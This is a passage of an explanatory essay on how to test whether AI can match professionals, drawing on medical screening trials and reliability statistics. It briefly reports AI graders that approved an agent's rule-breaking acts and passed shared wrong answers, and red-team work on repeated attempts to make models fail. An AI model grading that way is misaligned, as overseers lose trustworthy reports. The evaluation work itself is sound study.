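In pharmacies the range is even wider. *The Dispensing Error Rate in an App-Based, Semaglutide-Supported Weight-Loss Service* cites a 2024 analysis of 62 studies that put the worldwide dispensing error rate at 1.6 percent, with results from 0 to 33 percent. Some of the studies divided the errors by the number of patients, and others by the number of doses or prescriptions. *Medication errors in community pharmacies* adds that researchers define errors differently. A study of several American pharmacies, cited in *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model*, counted only the wrong drug, strength or label and found 278 errors in 109,558 prescriptions, or 0.25 percent. If a program made mistakes in 0.5 percent of prescriptions, its maker could quote the 1.6 percent figure to show that its error rate was about a third of pharmacists', but by the 0.25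 percent figure its rate would be twice theirs.

In the early 2000s, researchers for the US Federal Highway Administration asked 49 state bridge inspectors to examine the same bridges. Inspectors rate the condition of a bridge's main parts from 0 to 9. According to *Routine Highway Bridge Inspection Condition Documentation Accuracy and Reliability*, 95 percent of the ratings fell within two points of the average, so two qualified inspectors could easily disagree about whether a part was in good or fair condition.

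None of these figures can be used directly as a target for an AI system. A fair test has to give the AI and the professionals the same cases and apply the same definition of error to both.

### Why agreement with doctors is a weak test

The reference standard is the answer that a test counts as right. Developers often use a professional's opinion because it is quick to obtain. This lowers an AI's score when it is right and the professional is wrong, and rewards it for making the same errors. If a doctor is right in 90 percent of cases, an AI that was always right would score only 90 percent, while one that gave the same answers as the doctor, mistakes included, would score 100 percent.

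Raw agreement can also be high by chance. If two readers each cleared 97 percent of women at random, they would agree on about 94 percent of them. Researchers use statistics such as Cohen's kappa to correct for chance agreement, but these don't correct for mistakes that both readers make.

Disagreement between an AI and professionals is also hard to interpret. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, the AI and the consultants disagreed in 319 readings, and the AI was right in just over half of them. By contrast, *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which studied children with brittle bone disease, reports that when at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were right 76 times out of 86. A majority of seven radiologists is harder to outperform than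 one consultant, and the AI in the second study may also have been worse at its task. In both studies, only an independent check on the right answer could show who was wrong.

A more careful method is to test whether the AI agrees with professionals as well as they agree with one another. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) takes several human judgements of each case, replaces one with the AI's and measures whether agreement within the panel falls, repeating this on many random resamples of the cases. An earlier version, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), compares the AI with each person in turn and accepts it if it does as well as at least half of them. Medical researchers have used similar tests on AI that detects seizures in newborns, in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), and on AI that works out the stage of lung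 tumours, in *SIFTING* (2026). Utah's regulators have made the same comparison for AI prescription renewals, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation.

Under this method, an AI no longer has to agree perfectly with people who disagree among themselves. Many systems still fail. Under the standard instructions, the models that Omar and colleagues tested passed in only 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set. But if every radiologist on a panel overlooks the same faint sign of a tumour, an AI that sees it reduces the agreement, while one that also overlooks it does not. The method also allows a larger drop in agreement when the professionals disagree more. By default, Omar and colleagues let disagreement grow by a tenth, so on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, human agreement of 0.9 may drop by 0.01, but human agreement of 0.4 may drop by 0.06. Passing shows that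 the AI's answers fall within the usual range of professional opinion, which can be wide.

The problem remains when AI systems do the grading. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its workday well, without giving them the list of checks. Four of the five missed more than half of the failed workdays. They often described the act that broke a rule and approved of it.

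A later biopsy or several years of follow-up is a better reference standard for cancer screening. Even this is incomplete, because doctors do not take biopsies from women whose mammograms look normal, and a missed cancer may take years to appear. For treatment advice, the nearest equivalent is patient outcomes. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a trial in Kenyan clinics where an AI aid improved how clinicians recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. Where outcomes take too long to measure, the best available standard may be a panel of experts who judge each case without seeing the AI's answer. The test then measures how well the AI matches expert opinion, and its makers should describe the result that way.

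### How much worse is acceptable?

No trial can prove that two error rates are exactly equal, so researchers try to show that the AI's error rate exceeds that of professionals by no more than an agreed amount, called the non-inferiority margin. They must set this margin before they see the results, or they could choose one that the AI was sure to meet.

Suppose a screening service has a sensitivity of 72 percent and the margin is 3 percentage points. The AI passes if the trial rules out a sensitivity below 69 percent. If the best estimate for the AI is 71 percent and the plausible range runs from 69.5 to 72.5, it passes. With the same estimate and a range from 67 to 75, it fails, because the trial was too small to rule out a sensitivity below 69 percent. An AI that passes may still be slightly worse than the service. In the Danish programme, a shortfall of 3 points would have meant about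 17 more missed cancers.

Researchers usually choose the margin themselves. Omar and colleagues leave it to whoever runs the test, and justify accepting some loss by noting that AI labels are cheaper than human ones. The tumour-staging study allowed agreement to drop by 0.5 percent. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index* compared two kinds of X-ray for measuring children's hips and set a margin of 3 degrees "by author consensus".

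This is reasonable when researchers only want to save money on labelling their own data. In a reserved task, the clinic or the vendor would save the money while patients would bear the extra errors. The public body that approves the AI should therefore set the margin and decide how heavily a serious error counts. Clinicians should advise it on how much harm each kind of error does, and patients on what they would accept in return for quicker or cheaper care. A single margin for the average would be too crude. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) offers a better model because it keeps the measures separate and sets a minimum result for each before testing starts.

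Regulators also have biases. The public is likely to blame them for a death caused by an AI they approved, and much less likely to blame them for cancers that radiologists keep missing because regulators rejected an AI. They may therefore choose a margin so narrow that no affordable trial could show that an AI meets it. Publishing the expected number of patients harmed under each choice would at least show the harm such a margin could cause.

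A regulator must also keep the comparator fixed. If each new system only has to come within 3 points of the previous one, performance could fall by 9 points over three generations without any system failing its test. Each new system should have to match the original human service, or the best system approved since.

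## How many cases it takes to prove reliability

The third premise is that someone can show the AI is reliable before it starts work and keep it reliable afterwards. Showing this beforehand depends largely on collecting enough test cases, and the number needed rises steeply as errors become rarer. A few thousand cases can establish an error rate of 1 or 2 percent. For a grave error that occurs once in 100,000 cases, testing alone would take about 300,000 cases.

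### When a test finds no errors

Suppose an AI system handles *n* cases without an error, and each case has the same chance *p* of producing one, independently of the others. The chance of a clean run is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

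Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a system makes no errors in n cases, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever someone reports an operation with no complications. Getting 250 cases right, roughly the number in an early phase of Utah's trials of AI prescribing, shows only that the error rate is below 1.2 percent. A thousand cases without an error show that it is below 0.3 percent, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A system that gets 1 percent of cases wrong would still get 250 in a row right about 8 percent of the time.

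A system can make errors and still pass, but the test must be longer. One error in *n* cases raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*, so a system with one error needs about 1,600 cases to show a rate below 0.3 percent. Its developers cannot avoid the longer test by correcting the error and rerunning the same cases, because they would then have fitted the system to the test.

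Researchers now apply the same arithmetic to language models. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), models translated plain descriptions into SysML, a formal language that engineers use to describe systems. Only 51 percent of first attempts conformed to the required format, but all 604 cases eventually did after a checker returned the errors for correction. The study concludes that the failure rate is below about 0.5 percent for cases like those tested. This rate measures only whether a design conforms to the format, not whether the design is good.

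Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined safety tests in which people try to make a model give harmful answers. If a model passes all 520 prompts in a widely used set, that is good evidence that its rate of harmful answers is 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent, because the result is nearly 14 times as likely at the lower rate. But it is hardly any evidence that the rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, because the result is then only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. Kaur concludes that current tests are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

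### Showing that the AI is no worse than professionals

The rule of three puts a bound on the AI's errors without comparing them with anyone else's. For a comparison, researchers can send some cases to the AI and others to professionals, then test whether the AI's error rate exceeds theirs by less than the non-inferiority margin. If the true error rates are *p*₁ for the AI and *p*₂ for the professionals, and the margin is *d*, each arm of the trial needs about this many cases:

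*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂))²

If *z*₁ is set to 1.645, an AI that is worse by the full margin has a 5 percent chance of passing. If *z*₂ is set to 0.84, an AI with the assumed error rate has an 80 percent chance of passing, which statisticians call 80 percent power.

Suppose both arms have an error rate of 2 percent and the margin is 0.5 percentage points. The first term is 6.18, the second is 0.0392 and the denominator is 0.000025, so each arm needs about 9,700 cases. Halving the margin would quadruple that number. With the original margin, about 2,100 cases per arm would be enough if the AI's true error rate were 1.5 percent. A strict margin is therefore much easier to meet for a system that is clearly better than professionals.

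Trials that measure serious errors must be larger because those errors are rarer. If the serious-error rate is 0.1 percent in both arms and the margin is 0.05 percentage points, each arm needs about 49,000 cases. In cancer screening, sensitivity is measured only among women who have cancer, so the sample size depends on the number of cancers. Showing that an AI comes within 3 percentage points of a service with a sensitivity of 72 percent would take about 2,800 cancers per arm, or some 260,000 screenings at the rate in the Danish programme described earlier.

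Giving the AI and the professionals the same cases greatly reduces the number of cases needed. In the 2 percent example, about 9,700 cases in total would be enough if their errors were unrelated, and about 4,900 if half of each side's errors fell on the same cases. This works well for stored images but less well when a decision changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a safety monitor that makes a self-driving car brake. The car's safe arrival does not show that it needed to brake, so an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't. The same problem arises if an AI refuses to renew a prescription and the patient stays well.

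Somebody also has to establish the right answer in thousands of cases. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes having a language model grade a large set of answers and using a small set graded by people to correct for its mistakes. The correction is important because AI graders tend to share errors with the systems they grade. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models used as graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

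### Why 1,000 cases can be worth only 170

These formulas assume the cases are independent. Test cases usually come in clusters, such as patients from the same clinic or images from the same scanner, and an AI that fails on one image from a badly adjusted scanner will probably fail on others. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ measures how strongly errors within a cluster are correlated. ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all the cases in a cluster succeed or fail together.

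If a test uses 50 cases from each of 20 clinics, and the correlation between results within a clinic (ρ) is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 1,000 cases then carry about as much information as 170 independent ones. If the test found no errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate would be roughly 1.8 percent instead of 0.3. With this ρ, no number of cases from 20 clinics can be equivalent to more than 200 independent ones, whereas five cases from each of 200 clinics would be equivalent to about 710. A regulator should ask how many sites a test covered as well as how many cases.

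Even a perfectly random sample leaves the problem of what engineers call common-cause failure, in which one fault produces the same error in many cases. Suppose an AI system mishandles a combination of drugs that appears in 1 of every 5,000 renewals. A test of 1,000 random cases has an 82 percent chance of missing the fault. If the system then handles 10 million renewals a year, it will make the same mistake for 2,000 patients. A doctor with the same blind spot would harm only their own patients. But once someone notices the fault in the AI, a single correction protects everyone.

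Having a second AI check the first would help less than one might expect. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers worked separately from one specification to write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, but used AI coding agents instead of human programmers. Of the 69 programs the agents wrote, 48 passed an entrance test of 200 random cases without an error. When run on a million cases, those 48 failed an average of 387 times each. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

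Ron and colleagues also let the programs vote in groups of three, which reduced the average number of failures to 131. Of these groups, 68 percent had no failures. But if the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure in the million cases.

Language models from different companies also share errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

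*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that such findings depend on what the analyst assumes independent models would do, and that the excess agreement can nearly disappear under other assumptions. This is a fair criticism of claims about why models agree, but it matters less to a patient, who is unprotected whenever both systems make the same mistake for any reason.

### Different patients and determined users

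A test result applies to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose an AI makes errors in 1 percent of simple cases and 6 percent of complicated ones. If a tenth of the test cases are complicated, its error rate on the test is 1.5 percent. At a hospital where 40 percent of cases are complicated, its error rate is 3 percent.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a way to correct existing tests by sorting the cases into classes, estimating how often each class will occur in use and re-weighting the results accordingly. Re-weighting cannot make up for missing cases. If only 50 of 1,000 error-free cases involved children, the upper bound on the error rate for children is about 6 percent, and if none did, the test provides no evidence about them.

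Users may also look for cases in which the system fails. Kaur points out that a failure rate depends on both the model and how people probe it, so it can change while the model stays the same. If an AI prescriber approves 1 percent of improper requests, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 39 percent chance of getting the drug.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out how repeated attempts affect tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task. In one example, an agent fails all ten attempts at each of a task's four steps. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, these results show with 97.5 percent confidence that it has at most a 1 percent chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, that limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures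 assume that no step is ever easier in use than in the test.

A patient who tries to get a drug by changing the answers on a form can build on earlier attempts by remembering which answers got past each question. Testing each request as if it came from a new patient would miss this problem. The service can limit it by linking repeated requests from one person and sending them to a professional.

### The limits of testing

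Engineers debated how much testing it takes to prove aircraft software reliable long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy of the system, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

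Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without a failure, they can expect only a 50% chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one. Finding and repairing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the common ones appear first. In one military system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

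*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to show that the cars were at least as safe on those measures.

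For most tasks reserved for professionals, the reliability target is much less demanding than for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini noted that where people often fail, as in some surgery, a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk. Professionals make ordinary errors often enough that a trial can compare an AI's error rate with theirs. The limits of testing matter for fatal errors that professionals rarely make.

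### What can supplement testing

Conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with evidence from before the test, but uses only the conclusions the assessor can justify from that earlier evidence. An assessor might say, "I am 90 percent confident that this system meets its design goal," without specifying how likely each possible failure rate is. The method then uses the least favourable probabilities for those failure rates that are consistent with the statement.

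In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) recalculated the requirement of 275 million miles to account for an assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that self-driving cars are 100 times as safe as human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that the cars are at least as safe as those drivers. An assessor who starts out 10 percent confident needs 476 million.

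The same formula works for prescriptions. Suppose the regulator wants 95 percent confidence that a grave error occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, and the design goal is 1 in a million. If the regulator starts with 90 percent confidence that the system meets the design goal, about 7,500 cases without a grave error are enough. If it starts with 10 percent, it needs about 52,000. The method makes the source of confidence explicit, but it can't supply the starting figure. A company with an interest in selling the system should not choose that figure.

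Part of the initial confidence might come from the system's design. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that testing alone would need about three billion runs without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a billion. It proposes proving mathematically that the program is correct for most inputs and testing only the rest. If the proof covered 99.9 percent of the cases that occur in use, about three million failure-free runs on the remaining 0.1 percent would be enough.

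Formal proof cannot cover reading a mammogram, because nobody can write a formal definition of what cancer looks like on one. It suits hard limits around an AI, such as a separate program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum. Even there, Littlewood and Strigini warned, a proof concerns a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out something important. A developer's good record is weaker evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if all eight of a company's earlier systems met the standard, an observer with no other information should give the ninth a 90 percent chance of meeting it.

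Narrowing the system's scope also helps, although the rule of three still applies. A system that renews only blood-pressure drugs for stable adults handles fewer kinds of case, so a test of a given size covers each kind better. The developer can also exclude the cases in which an error would be most dangerous, which makes a less strict bound acceptable. The system then has to recognise which cases to hand over, and the developer has to test that ability separately.

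Simulation is more promising for many reserved tasks than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, their million years shrink to 1.3 years. Much professional paperwork fits this description, since a computer can replay a year of prescription requests in hours. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observe that when simulated tests are easy to run, the doubt shifts to the test equipment and the answer key. If the simulated patients never misunderstand a question, even a billion tests will not show how the system treats people who do.

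Records from actual use can add evidence if they are detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad show that when logs count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers, even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A clinic should therefore record which kind of error occurred and in which version of the system.

### After an update

After an update, the old test results describe a different system. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the software. With a language model, a change meant to improve one kind of answer can unintentionally alter others.

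Zhao and colleagues calculated how much extra testing this uncertainty requires. After the first version of a self-driving car has completed its 69 million miles, a new version needs no further testing if the assessor is certain that it is no worse. At 99 percent confidence it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80 percent about 170 million, well over twice what the first version needed. The assessor must therefore be very confident that an update is no worse before old results save much testing.

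Comparing the two versions directly can take less work. Suppose the old and new versions make the same decision in each of 10,000 representative stored cases. By the rule of three, they differ in at most 0.03 percent of cases, so the new version's error rate can exceed the old one's by no more than 0.03 percentage points. This comparison doesn't require knowing the right answers. If the versions differ in 100 cases, experts need to examine only those 100 to see whether the update increased or reduced errors on the stored set. The method works for decisions such as approving or refusing a renewal, but not for free text, where two versions will rarely use the same words. It also requires the vendor to keep the old version available and to announce every change before it reaches patients.

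## Evidence from screening images read without a doctor

Breast screening offers the strongest evidence on the second premise, that the AI is at least as reliable as the professional. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, so researchers can remove one human reading at a time and see which cancers the service then misses. They have done this in stages, from using AI only to support radiologists to letting it clear women without any radiologist reading their images.

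### When a radiologist still reads every image

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram, sent the low-risk ones to one radiologist and the high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

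*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The non-inferiority margin allowed the rate with AI support to be up to 20 percent higher, a ratio of 1.20. The plausible range for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI group narrowly met the margin.

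Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, while sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent without it. The difference in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Two large random groups should contain about the same number of cancers, so apart from some chance variation, most of the additional cancers probably correspond to tumours that women in the other group still had, undetected, two years later. Finding such a tumour early helps a woman only if it would have become dangerous, and some never would, but each one found raises the measured sensitivity. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78 percent.

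MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two radiologists for most images, but not that AI can read images alone. Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI." The trial used only one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

### When AI replaces the second radiologist

In the ScreenTrustCAD study at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and an image that the AI flagged went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

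One radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. The AI alone found 246, which met the study's test of non-inferiority, and it would have reduced false positives from 1,382 to 768 per 100,000 women. All three readers together found 269, which was every cancer the study could count, because a cancer entered the figures only if at least one reader had flagged it. By that count, the AI alone missed 23 cancers and the two radiologists missed 19. The AI alone could have cleared women without a radiologist, but the consensus discussion still decided which of the flagged women to recall for more tests.

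Three studies from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), all published in March 2026, show what can go wrong between a good test result and a working service. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google system on stored mammograms from 115,973 women and followed their records for 39 months. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1 percent and the first human reader 43.7 percent. Both figures are low because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one three years later. The AI's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3 percent against 95.2 percent. The difference was well within the allowed margin of 5 percentage points, but that margin was generous, since a fall of 5 points would have roughly doubled false alarms.

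The researchers then ran the system silently at 12 London screening sites, where it read new images without affecting anyone's care. The AI gives each image a score and recommends a recall when the score is above a threshold, which had been chosen using images taken around 2016. In the first weeks, in 2023 and 2024, the AI recommended recalling 11.3 percent of women at one screening service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent. After the researchers reset the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent. Newer X-ray machines were part of the cause, and the human readers had also begun recalling a smaller share of women. The AI still ranked images by risk as well as before, but without the new threshold the service would have recalled two to three times as many women as its radiologists did.

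Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the same Google system as a replacement for the second reader, using the records of 45,602 women. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, a pair of human readers decided. At one of the two centres, the pairs also reviewed every recall on which the AI and the first reader agreed. This arrangement was non-inferior to two human readers, with a sensitivity of 49.2 percent against 48.0 and a specificity of 96.8 percent against 96.5. Human readers did half as many first and second readings but had 53 percent more cases to arbitrate.

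The arbiters removed a large number of false alarms. They also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or would soon be diagnosed with it, including 80 whose cancers the original screening had missed. These cases do not show that the AI should have made the final decision. An expert had marked the cancer's location in 84 of them, and in 36 of those the AI had not located it correctly, so the arbiters were often right to see nothing at the spot it had marked.

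*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Aberdeen that used an AI to look for cancers that routine double reading had missed in 10,889 women. The AI flagged 1,345 examinations, radiologists recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer. The study also simulated ways of replacing some second readings with the AI. Its main design would have found 10.4 percent more cancers with up to 31 percent less reading. Nobody yet knows how many interval cancers these women will have. The AI could not be used for about a tenth of the examinations sent to it because they fell outside its intended use, so a service that relied on it would still need two radiologists for those women.

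*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled 100,000 women invited to NHS screening from the age of 50 and found that replacing both human readers with AI was very likely the most cost-effective choice. It estimated savings of about £26 million a year, from a programme that costs nearly £200 million. These results depend on the accuracy figures used in the model, and according to the study, the AI's small advantage in accuracy may shrink in routine use.

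### When no radiologist reads the low-risk images

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, went furthest in letting AI read images without a doctor. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the trial assessed the examinations of 31,301 women under two strategies in parallel. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. It labelled those scoring 1 to 7 as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The program cleared 19,917 examinations this way, nearly two-thirds of the total.

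| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Share of women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |

The AI strategy required 63.6 percent less reading, found about 15 percent more cancers (30 more) and recalled about 15 percent more women (roughly 220 more). It passed the test for cancer detection but failed the one for recalls, which allowed a relative increase of up to 5 percent. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that recalls did meet the test, but an increase of nearly 15 percent exceeds that limit.

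The design was paired, so each woman served as her own comparison. With different women in each group, one group might by chance have had more cancers than the other. Pairing also protected the women, because two radiologists read every image under the standard strategy, including those the AI had cleared. Those readings let the researchers identify what the AI would have missed.

Together, the two strategies found 252 different cancers. Both found the same 174, only the AI strategy found 54, and only the standard strategy found 24. Of the 24 that the AI strategy missed, 11 were in examinations that the AI had cleared, and 13 were in examinations that radiologists had read with AI support and passed as normal.

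The trial's 15 percent increase in detection came entirely from the images that radiologists read with the AI's help, where the strategy found 54 additional cancers and missed 13. Clearing images without a radiologist cannot find additional cancers, and here it missed 11. The increase is therefore an argument for AI support, and autonomous clearing has to be justified by the work it saves.

That justification is fairly strong. If two radiologists had also read the 19,917 cleared examinations, they would have needed 39,834 readings to find 11 cancers, or about 3,600 per cancer. The standard strategy needed about 316. The 11 cancers were also hard to see. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that in 91 percent of them, only one of the two radiologists had noticed anything. A service short of radiologists could probably find more cancers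 by using their time elsewhere, for example to invite more women for screening. If the saved time only reduces the budget, the women with those 11 cancers are worse off and nobody's health improves.

ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. The fair comparison is 24 to 54, because the radiologists in the AI strategy missed another 13. The company states that neither its American nor its European approval covers autonomous use.

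Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast from many X-rays, and the other two were in women who had ordinary mammograms. Judging by the reduction in reading for each method, the AI cleared about 9,150 tomosynthesis examinations and 10,760 mammograms, so it missed roughly 1 cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations and 1 per 5,400 cleared mammograms. The ratio is very uncertain with so few cancers, but a regulator would have good reason to approve the two uses separately. *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, also notes that few studies have tested AI on tomosynthesis.

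The paired design cannot show how many interval cancers the AI strategy would lead to. If the AI cleared a woman and the radiologists found her cancer, she was treated, so her cancer could not appear a year later as an interval cancer the AI had missed. Cancers that both strategies missed may still appear, but they count equally against both. The trial also cannot show whether the additional cancers were worth finding. The AI strategy found 35 percent more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do, but only 10 percent more invasive cancers. A randomised trial that left the low-risk images unread by radiologists could answer both questions, at some risk to the women in it.

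Transpara has also changed since AITIC, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45 percent. The update seems to have made the program better at recognising cancers that radiologists also find, but not those they miss.

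H.R. 8526 would allow AI in the United States to interpret every mammogram and decide which women to recall, but none of these trials tested that use. In AITIC, the AI could only clear women, and radiologists read all the suspicious images.

### Devices that regulators already allow to work alone

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AutoPap, an automated microscope that sorts Pap smears, the cell samples doctors use to look for early signs of cervical cancer. Laboratories using it could file up to a quarter of the slides as normal without a person examining them.

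In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Reuters' *U.S. FDA approves AI device to detect diabetic eye disease* (2018) described it as the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. A family doctor's practice can therefore use it without an eye specialist.

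*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports the evidence behind the decision. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. To meet the pass marks set beforehand, IDx-DR needed a sensitivity above 85 percent and a specificity above 82.5 percent. It achieved a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent. Only 198 participants had the eye disease being screened for, so the sensitivity figure is imprecise. Its plausible range is 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true value could be below the pass mark.

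The AI's answers were judged against those of a specialist reading centre, which had wider photographs and a scan of the retina's layers. The trial therefore shows how often the AI was right, but not whether an eye doctor would have done better with the same photographs as the AI. The FDA accepted a device that misses about one in eight patients with the disease. That is easier to defend given that, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, many patients go without screening because eye specialists are scarce, patients don't attend or doctors don't refer them.

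According to Review of Optometry, the FDA also excluded some patients from the test, including people with blurred vision or floaters, people who have had eye surgery, and pregnant women with diabetes. Someone in the clinic has to ask about these things before taking the photograph, so even this autonomous device depends on a person to ensure that it is used only on eligible patients. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials of a competing system, AEYE-DS. The trials included more than 1,200 patients and again compared the system's results with those of a reading centre.

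In Europe, companies need a CE mark to sell a medical device. According to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Oxipit obtained the first one for software that reports chest X-rays as normal on its own. They cite studies in which such software reached sensitivities above 99 percent, but only with a threshold so cautious that it cleared 28 to 67 percent of the normal images. The reduction in reporting work also depends on how many X-rays are normal. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, only 29 percent were normal and the AI could identify half of them, which would have reduced the work by about 15 percent.

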